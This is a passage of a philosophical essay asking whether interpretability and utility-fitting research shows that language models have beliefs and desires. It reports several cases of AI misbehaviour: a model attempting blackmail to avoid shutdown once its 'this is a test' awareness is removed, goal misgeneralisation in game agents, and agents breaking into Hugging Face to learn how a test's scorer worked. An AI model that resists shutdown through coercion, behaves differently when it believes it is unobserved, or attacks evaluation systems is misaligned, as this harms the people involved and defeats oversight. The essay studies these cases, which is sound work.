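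Researchers might instead find that they can't properly edit one fact in a model without also editing the facts connected to it, as with the baking temperature. Beliefs would then be only moderately discrete, which is all Corbi thinks common sense requires.

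## Whether sparse features give networks discrete units

ROME changes a layer's weights without first identifying which separate items, if any, the model uses. Other researchers have looked for such items, which they call features, in models' activations. If a model's features are separate in the right way, Ramsey and colleagues concluded too quickly that a distributed network has no discrete parts.

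### Why one unit responds to many things

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data to see when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. They call this superposition. It works when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. The features still interfere with each other, so reading one also picks up traces of others, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter them out.

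Suppose a layer with two units has to represent a hotel, a train and a refrigerator. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the hotel, (−0.5, 0.87) for the train and (−0.5, −0.87) for the refrigerator. The first unit then responds to all three, so it stands for none of them. We read a feature by measuring how far the activations lie along its direction.

| What is active | Activations | Hotel reading | Train reading | Refrigerator reading |
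|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Train | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Hotel and train | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the hotel feature is active, the other two readings are −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero then gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. When two features are active, the layer still shows which two, but at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features seldom occur together.

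A threshold makes room for a third item, which the four-weight network could not hold without interference, but the items are harder to remove. If an experimenter deletes everything along the hotel's direction, the train's activations change from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and its reading falls from 1 to 0.75. She can avoid this by subtracting the hotel's vector only when the hotel's reading is positive.

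### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list *f*, with one number for each item in the dictionary, and its decoder uses the list to rebuild the vector:

*f* = *σ*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d.

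The function *σ* keeps the numbers in *f* from being negative and makes most of them zero. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one item. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*).

The first term is the reconstruction error. *S*(*f*) is a penalty for using many items, often the sum of the numbers in *f*, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

Two dictionaries could rebuild the train's activations, (−0.5, 0.87), without error. One contains the train's direction and uses it at a strength of 1. The other contains (−1, 0) and (0, 1) and uses them at strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the first dictionary, even though nobody gave the autoencoder labels for trains.

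Anthropic's interpretability team used this method in October 2023 to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024 the company applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the leading language models. Chalmers reports that the largest dictionary had 34 million items, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the items seemed interpretable, though Claude itself interpreted them.

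One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Amplifying this feature made Claude talk about the bridge constantly. But other bridges could also activate it, and only slightly more than half of London's 32 boroughs had features of their own.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A list of active features does not show which of them the model used. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues addressed this by building a replacement model that uses sparsely active features in place of the original model's feed-forward networks. For any prompt, they can draw an attribution graph showing how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

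In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model with 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". In their graph of how the features interacted, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer.

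They then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which stored item a distributed network had used in an inference. The question now makes sense, at least for intermediate steps, and experimenters can check the answer. The graph also covers the kind of case where Clark's test failed, in which either of two beliefs would have been enough. It shows both the route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and both contributed to the network's answer.

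But the item in the middle is the concept of Texas, not the stored fact that Dallas is in Texas. If that fact appears anywhere in the graph, it is in the connection from the Dallas features to the Texas features. A graph shows only the connections that matter for one prompt, so it is far from a list of what the model has stored.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why such a list is hard to make. In the two-unit layer, anything that reads the hotel's direction also receives −0.5 from the train, even if the network has learned nothing that links hotels with trains. A full list of the connections between features would include many accidental links like this one, which would be hard to tell from links the network has learned. Olah, Turner and Conerly say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem.

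The graphs also leave a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues say that they gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. One success is enough to refute the claim that no distributed network can have identifiable steps, but it does not show that most of a model's inferences have them.

### Whether the features are natural units

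Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the items in these dictionaries are the basic units of a model's computation. A list of such units should be unique and complete, and no item on it should break down into others. The researchers compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items.

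The small dictionaries lacked some of the items found in larger ones. In one dictionary of 1,536 items, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary of 768. Adding unmatched items to the smaller dictionary improved its reconstructions on average.

The sparsity penalty causes a different problem in larger dictionaries. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" at right angles, each at a strength of 1. A dictionary with an item for each uses a total strength of 2 to represent a blue square. A dictionary with a single item for "blue square", pointing halfway between them, uses 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combined item even if the model handles colour and shape separately. A small dictionary might describe three colours and three shapes with six items, while a larger one uses nine, one for each combination.

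To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 items. This second autoencoder had 2,304 items and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. On average, the items accounted for 55 percent of the variation in the original directions. This is good evidence that many features are compounds, though the unexplained 45 percent may include whatever is specific to Einstein.

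Features can also split in larger dictionaries. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. In a related problem called feature absorption, a general feature doesn't respond to some cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" may not respond to "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Anyone relying on the general feature to find words beginning with "s" would miss some without knowing it.

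Dictionaries can differ even when the data and the model are the same. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title states that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two training runs produce different dictionaries, at most one of them can be the correct list of features.

Some of what a model represents may not consist of single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a group of GPT-2's features for the days of the week forms a circle. The circle takes up two dimensions and represents the order of the days as well as the days themselves. A dictionary with one item for each day leaves out that order.

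Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed some people who wanted to use them. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests. Defenders can reply that a probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for, whereas an autoencoder can find things nobody expected. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports features that mix several concepts and features that duplicate one another, but it also cites a position paper that recommends the method for discovering unknowns. Leask and colleagues also think autoencoders may be useful, and suggest choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task. This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it gives up the claim that would help a realist most, that the dictionary lists the model's own parts, because such a list would not change with the task.

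### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another way of picking out directions, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts, so the direction reflects what the model is generally disposed to say rather than what it is about to say in one context.

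They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required two steps, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

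The "ant" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer, 6. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect earlier in the network, which suggests the model uses "spider" to work out the number of legs.

A single direction can also serve several inferences, which is the sort of role Fodor expected a mental symbol to have. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

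However, much of the model's processing does not depend on these directions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" after a passage in Spanish, the model named a different language and suggested a different famous author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They also found that the model does not need these directions to recall a fact in one step. The directions account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. The lens is therefore best at showing information the model is actively reasoning with, and shows much less about the facts it has stored.

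The lens starts with one direction for each token, so it does not show where one concept ends and another begins. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear clearly. There are also more tokens than dimensions, so the same activation vector can be written as a sum of these directions in many ways.

### Concepts without attitudes

Most features in either kind of list resemble concepts. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model puts them together, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model organises them in ways the lens cannot detect. To recover propositions, a researcher would have to combine a list of features with something like Feng and colleagues' binding probes.

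An attitude is even harder to find. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", are often active before it starts the second line, and suppressing them changes how the line ends. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. The "rabbit" feature seems to act as part of a plan, but a "green" feature that served as a plan in one poem also responded to the word "green" in many other contexts. A feature is a plan because of when it is active and what it affects. This fits Fodor's account of the belief box and the desire box, but it means no feature in the dictionary is itself the attitude.

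The closest thing to a judgment comes from a test in which Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. As the model processed the scenario, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and related words. With them removed, the model's output described the scenario as a test 3 percent of the time instead of 71 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials instead of none.

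Those directions affected both what the model said and what it did, which is some of what we would expect from a belief that the scenario was a test. But the "fictional" direction would presumably also be active while the model summarised a novel, so it does not mean "this situation is a test" on its own. It acts as a judgment about the situation only together with the rest of what the model represents.

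### Whether the separateness belongs to the tool

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation vector as a short list of separate items because its training penalises other kinds of description. It would produce such a list even for a model whose states varied smoothly, just as contour lines divide a smooth hillside into bands. Dennett similarly suspected that people's beliefs seem discrete because of how we describe them.

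Better evidence would come from how the model itself processes the supposed items, and Gurnee and colleagues provide some. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually too. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. They measured this without the lens, so the lens did not create the jump.

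They also found that the model's feed-forward networks amplify the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but do not similarly amplify the output directions of ordinary units. Neither result concerns stored facts, but both are evidence that at least some concepts are discrete in the model itself, not just in a description of it.

To show the same for a whole dictionary, researchers would need to find that separate training runs produce the same items even when the dictionaries differ in size. Suppressing one item should also do less damage to unrelated answers than suppressing an arbitrary mixture of items. A test for the standing beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind would have to involve connections as well as features. An experimenter would identify the connection that links Dallas to Texas in the model, show that the model relies on it across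 many prompts, and remove it. The model should then no longer give the correct state for Dallas, but should still give correct answers that Houston is in Texas and that Dallas is a city.

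## Desires and utility functions in trained agents

Sydney believed there was beer in the fridge, but she would not have got up if she had not wanted one. The claim that a trained agent wants something can mean that its trainers rewarded it for getting that thing, that its choices fit a utility function that ranks the thing highly, or that a state inside it represents the thing and steers its actions towards it. An agent can meet any one of these conditions without the others, and only the third is close to what a realist means by a desire.

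### What reward does in training

In reinforcement learning, a network acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights. One of the simplest algorithms, REINFORCE, changes the weights after each action by

*α* × *R* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*).

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to action *a* in situation *s*, and the term with ∇ is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. *R* is the reward that followed, and *α* is a small number that sets the step size. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The network need not receive *R* as an input, so it can get high reward without representing reward.

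In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that we should not expect training to produce "reward optimizers", agents that reliably choose getting reward without completing their task over completing the task without reward. If trainers rewarded an agent for eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward anyway. Turner's reason was that reward shapes how an agent chooses without becoming the thing it pursues. He later limited the claim to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a network's actions directly and do not use a model of what those actions will lead to.

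The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern Branwen's reply that a broad range of algorithms do aim at reward. His reply is strongest for programs that choose actions by predicting the reward of several plans and carrying out the best one. We therefore have to know how a system chooses its actions before we can infer much from its reward about what it wants.

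Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. They trained a network to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Nothing in its training had favoured reaching the coin over reaching the end. In another game, they rewarded a network for opening chests, which required keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected more than it could use.

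Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. But the experiment shows only how the CoinRun network behaves. The network might represent the end of the level as a destination, or it might only have a habit of moving right.

### What a utility function requires

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if they meet four conditions:

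- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

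We can then assign numbers, called utilities, to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates with these numbers. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option has complete and transitive preferences over any list of outcomes. We could predict all its choices by giving earlier words higher utilities, such as "beer" over "kayak", though the program only compares letters. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) note in *Incoherent Values?* that philosophers often argue that such representations "come cheap". Jessica jokes about this in her dialogue about the decision theorist. After the audience objects to every term he uses, he announces that the audience's utility function puts nearly all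 its weight on "semantic hygiene".

Someone can also have desires that no utility function can represent. A woman who prefers beer to tea, tea to wine, and wine to beer has intransitive preferences, but she may still want a beer.

### The fitted utilities of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

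Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((*μ*_x − *μ*_y) / √(*σ*_x² + *σ*_y²)).

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for 0, more than 0.5 for positive numbers and less for negative ones. If the kayak has a mean of 1, ten dollars has a mean of 0, and each has a variance *σ*² of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the language model should choose the kayak 84 percent of the time.

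Some patterns of choice cannot fit this formula. Suppose a model chooses beer over tea, tea over wine, and wine over beer, each 70 percent of the time. Beer would then need a higher mean than tea, tea a higher mean than wine, and wine a higher mean than beer, which is impossible. Changing the variances does not help, because the square root is always positive. Any fit must therefore give at least one of the three preferences a probability of 50 percent or less.

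A utility function can fit a model's choices well only if those choices are mostly consistent. If a model settled each preference by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1 percent of the time in the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted new choices better for larger models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

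*Utility Engineering* concludes that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", some of them disturbing. To compare numbers of lives, it fits the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each country, where *N* is the number of people saved. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive to small differences in utility. If *a* were 0.5 for both countries, a difference of 1.15 between the utilities of saving the same number of people in each would produce a ratio of ten to one, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

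Linear probes could predict these utilities from the activations of larger models, which is some evidence that the models represent them internally. But the models may not use this information to choose. A training experiment comes closer to a causal test. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The model named its highest-utility option for 36.6 percent of open questions before training and 30.0 percent afterwards. Its free answers therefore matched the new ranking almost as often as they had matched the old one, though it usually named some other option both times.

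### Whether the preferences depend on the question

In a further experiment for *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison. Khan and colleagues concluded that the ranking resulted largely from how researchers had posed the question.

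*Utility Engineering* already contained a partial reply. Indifferent models often give the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome is listed first. Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, and Mazeika and colleagues found that it made the utilities fit much better. A forced choice therefore need not create a ranking where there is none. They also noted that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked outright, so its neutral answers may be a trained response to a sensitive question. Still, a ranking that disappears when the model is allowed not to choose is at most a way of breaking ties, and we would hardly call that a desire in a person.

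Mazeika and colleagues had also shown that the utilities barely changed when they translated the questions, reworded them or surrounded them with unrelated software logs. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead. They had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories survived, but rankings within categories varied considerably, and the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. (If *a* is 0.5, this takes a change of only about 0.45 in utility, so exchange rates exaggerate the instability just as they exaggerate the preferences.)

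In a separate test, the models ranked fifteen countries on traits such as having "better vibes". Their choices differed significantly in 37 percent of comparisons between two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and the smallest model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, was the least sensitive, with 15. This makes it risky to infer a desire from answers in a single setting. It is weaker evidence that the models have no desires, because a journalist also writes differently for different readers without changing what she wants, and the video script task required the model to speak as its user.

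Ajayi and colleagues tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. As the versions improve, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them over a given outcome. The 16 model configurations passed this test for an average of 59.5 percent of the ladder-outcome pairings, even though they picked the better of two versions on the same ladder 97.3 percent of the time. Larger models were not consistently better. The small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 percent without written reasoning, and 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent with it.

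These scores are hard to interpret because the test is both too strict and too lenient. A pairing fails if just one extra answer out of twenty goes the wrong way, and the lowest score, 10.1 percent, belongs to a model whose choices came very close to a steadily rising curve. But a model also passes if it ignores the differences between versions and always picks the same side. The failures were concentrated in certain subjects, which is more informative. Models scored about 40 percent on religion and personal freedom, but 68 percent on life and species (89 percent with reasoning). They may have fairly settled preferences about some things and not others.

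Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could reproduce models' judgments of what a person would pay for various items. But these were estimates of someone else's preferences, so their inconsistency is little evidence about any desires the models may have.

### Whether a preferred outcome motivates a model

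Many philosophers hold that a desire disposes its owner to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities do this. The utilities they fitted to the choices of seven models predicted new choices correctly 94.4 percent of the time. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract or an incident report, or to translate a text from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

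| What the two prompts compared | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well, or not | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since urging them to try harder improved their work. But even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives improved their work no more than offering nothing. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that the utilities are not desires that motivate models in the way similar preferences might motivate an animal.

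A conscientious translator may work equally hard for clients she likes and dislikes, so steady effort does not prove that someone has no preferences. A model might also treat the sponsor as fictional. But the outcomes promised in the prompt could affect the quality of the work, since harmful ones lowered it. The fitted utilities are best read as describing a narrow disposition to answer comparison questions, and researchers should not assume that this disposition carries over to other conduct. Zhou and Ackerman report that a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues found that it carried over to advice about donations and to refusals, but not reliably to task performance. Neither result rules out desires that the comparison questions miss.

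### Goals inside game-playing networks

Researchers can search for goals more directly in small networks that play games, because they can alter a possible goal and see where the agent goes. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on features of the maze such as the distance to the cheese.

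The researchers examined a middle layer with 128 channels, each a grid of activations that roughly maps the maze, and found that eleven tracked the cheese. Raising a single activation in one of these channels could draw the mouse to the corresponding place, but this worked better for some places than for others, so they had only partial control. The representation therefore influenced the mouse's behaviour, and the researchers described it as redundant and distributed. It was separate enough for them to identify and alter, but no single channel constituted the goal. They did not find a similar circuit for the corner.

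The cheese channels may not amount to a desire. They represent where the cheese is, so altering them might give the network something like a false belief without changing its goal. The desire would then be whatever makes the network steer towards the place the channels indicate, which presumably depends on the weights of later layers. To show that they had changed a desire, the researchers would need to make the network seek something else while it still represented the cheese's location correctly.

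Sokoban requires more foresight. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the game using reward alone, with no built-in planning procedure. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes on such a network to read, for each square, from which side the player would next step onto it and in which direction a box would next leave it. The probes showed that the network built up and revised routes before the player moved. When the researchers changed the network's activations to represent a different route, the player usually followed it.

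These plans were more separate than the cheese representation, since an experimenter could change the route at particular squares. They resemble intentions more than desires, because a route specifies what to do in one level, while the aim of getting boxes onto targets is the same in every level. The experiment did not isolate a state that represents this aim. Fodor could accept that, since he did not require a chess program to represent its own rules. But it means the clearest inner states in these agents are those that guide the pursuit of a goal, and the goal itself may be no more explicit than the rules in the chess program.

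### Whether any of this is desire

An eliminativist can say that these agents have many tendencies, each tied to particular circumstances, but no desires. The network in the maze tends to steer towards nearby cheese in some layouts and towards the corner in others. A language model ranks outcomes one way for a news article and another way for a video script, and neither ranking makes it work harder. We ordinarily expect a single desire to explain what someone chooses, how hard she tries and what she does in new situations. If a different state explains each of these, the agent has nothing that fits what we meant by a desire.

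This is a strong argument against treating the fitted utilities of language models as desires. It is weaker when applied to the game-playing networks, because people's desires also depend on circumstances, and a desire for cheese that arises only when cheese is close may still be a desire. When the cheese is in the corner, both of the network's tendencies move it in the same direction, as Alice's two desires did, but an experimenter can measure how much the cheese channels contribute to each move. A realist can treat this as a small example of a goal representation with its own causal role. To extend the claim to language models, she would need to find a state that plays this role across many tasks and is distinct from the model's representation of how things are.

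A Dennettian reply requires less, since Dennett counts a pattern as real if it simplifies our predictions. "It heads for the right-hand end" predicts the CoinRun network's behavior on new levels better than "It wants the coin" does. For language models, the broad ranking of outcomes that persists across tasks may also be a real pattern, while an exact exchange rate between two countries is mostly noise. People's choices also shift with the wording of a question, so some instability is compatible with desire. Dennett's view fits the present evidence best, provided we do not assume that a pattern in one kind of choice extends to others.

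### Explaining what agents do by their motives

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

Such an explanation at least implies what the agents would have done in other circumstances. They should have been much less likely to attack if they had already had a full description of the scorer, while being given a copy of the answers should have made less difference. Investigators could check this by rerunning the agents in a closed copy of the test. For Dennett, the motive would be real if such predictions succeeded, whatever the agents were like inside.

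If either motive would have been enough to produce the attack, removing one would not show which was at work, as with Clouseau's two beliefs. The explanation therefore has to be a claim about the process that led to the attack. An agent's written reasoning is some evidence about that process, but it can omit or misdescribe what produced the action. Altering the agent's internal states, as researchers did with the maze network, would give stronger evidence, but nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably for the motives of a large language model.

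The explanation also leaves open why the agents sought to understand the scorer. They might have been trying to get a high score, which would make them something like reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Or training might have rewarded attention to scorers so often that the agents now investigate them even when they have no score to gain, much as the CoinRun network runs to the right even when the coin is elsewhere. Convincing the agents that nobody would record their scores should stop the investigation if its purpose was a high score, but not if investigating scorers had become a goal or habit of its own.

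## New concepts to take the place of belief and desire

Revisionists want to keep the parts of everyday psychology that explain what a system does and replace the rest. They can accept that a language model's fitted utilities are not desires and that its truth direction may not be belief, and still look for states that play some of the same roles. Chalmers takes this approach. He agrees with the Churchlands that belief and desire are crude categories, as vague as much of ordinary language, and expects researchers to design better ones.

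### Generalised attitudes and thought logging

Chalmers calls the replacements generalised propositional attitudes. Everyday psychology may have no word for such an attitude, and its object need not be structured like a sentence. For example, a mouse's inner map of a barn can be accurate or inaccurate, even though its content would be awkward to express as a list of sentences. Like Schwitzgebel's belief*, these attitudes do not require consciousness.

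Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging. A thought-logging system would take a full description of how an AI system computes, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the AI system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

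In 1974, David Lewis imagined working out what a man called Karl believes and desires from a complete physical description of him. Nobody has such a description of a person, but researchers can come close to one for a neural network.

No existing method produces such a log. Probes and causal tracing test only propositions a researcher chose in advance, sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and a model's written reasoning is often incomplete or wrong.

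A complete log might also be infinite. If a system believes that the hotel is closed, it arguably also believes that the hotel is closed or the train is late, and the same holds for any other claim after the "or". Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or only the attitudes that someone asks about. But one network might store the "or" sentence separately, while another infers it from the fact about the hotel. If an experimenter deleted that fact, only the first would still accept the "or" sentence. To capture this difference, the log would need what Chalmers calls mechanism logging, which records the internal process behind each attitude.

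Chalmers considers the objection that we could explain an AI system entirely by its algorithm. He replies that people would struggle to understand such an explanation, that it would not give the system's reasons, and that it would miss what different systems have in common. He accepts that an explanation of this kind would often give better predictions. Another objection is that an AI system's psychology may be nothing like ours. Chalmers replies that the system should at least tend to do what it believes will bring about what it wants, because this is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are.

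*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a problem from W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. If a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of it, several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense, so there is no single correct log of its attitudes. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and think umbrellas keep people dry, or want to get wet and think umbrellas make people wet.

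To choose between such interpretations, Chalmers can look beyond behaviour to what usually causes an internal state and what happens when an experimenter changes it. This should rule out many rival logs, though perhaps not all. If two logs fitted the results of every experiment anyone could do, choosing between them would not affect our predictions, but we could not call either the one true record of what the system thinks.

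### Probabilities in place of belief

One candidate to replace belief is a calibrated probability. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. Language models are often overconfident, which researchers can correct by dividing a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. If the raw scores of two possible answers differ by 4.1, the higher-scoring answer gets a probability of 98 percent. Dividing both scores by 4.1 reduces this to 73 percent.

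Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether such probabilities predict what a model does. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The model's first-round confidence predicted when it would decline in the second round much better than the difficulty of the question did. At a confidence of about 77 percent, the model was equally likely to answer or decline.

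Kumaran and colleagues also changed the activations of Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters. Pushing them towards low confidence made the model decline 66.5 percent of the time, and pushing them towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0 percent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the direction in which they pushed the activations may partly represent the inclination to decline. They found that direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering over declining with questions on which it only slightly preferred answering. The GPT-4o result does not have this problem, because the researchers measured confidence before declining was an option.

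A calibrated probability can take the place of belief in judging how far to rely on a model's answer, but it does not show why the model gives that answer or what the model would infer from it.

### Maps, features and circuits in place of belief

A world model is an internal representation of how things are arranged, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board. It can guide many actions at once, as a large set of beliefs would, but it need not divide into separate beliefs. It also doesn't include an attitude such as belief, since a network could use the same kind of representation for the actual board and for a hypothetical one.

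In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found and altered routes inside a neural network that plays Sokoban. These routes are harder to fit into the everyday categories, because we could call one either a belief about what the player will do or an intention to do it. The term "plan on a map" describes such a route without requiring us to choose.

Features and circuits explain how a model reaches an answer in more detail than beliefs and desires do. Chalmers asks for reason logging, a record of which attitudes led to which. Anthropic's researchers produced something like this in 2025, when they traced and altered Claude's steps from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Such a circuit functions as an inference, but it covers only one prompt and does not include a general marker for what the model accepts.

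### Traits and policies in place of desire

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can find one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. They take the model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtract its average activations when it does not. Adding this vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector. Runjin Chen and colleagues used the method in 2025 to control a model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

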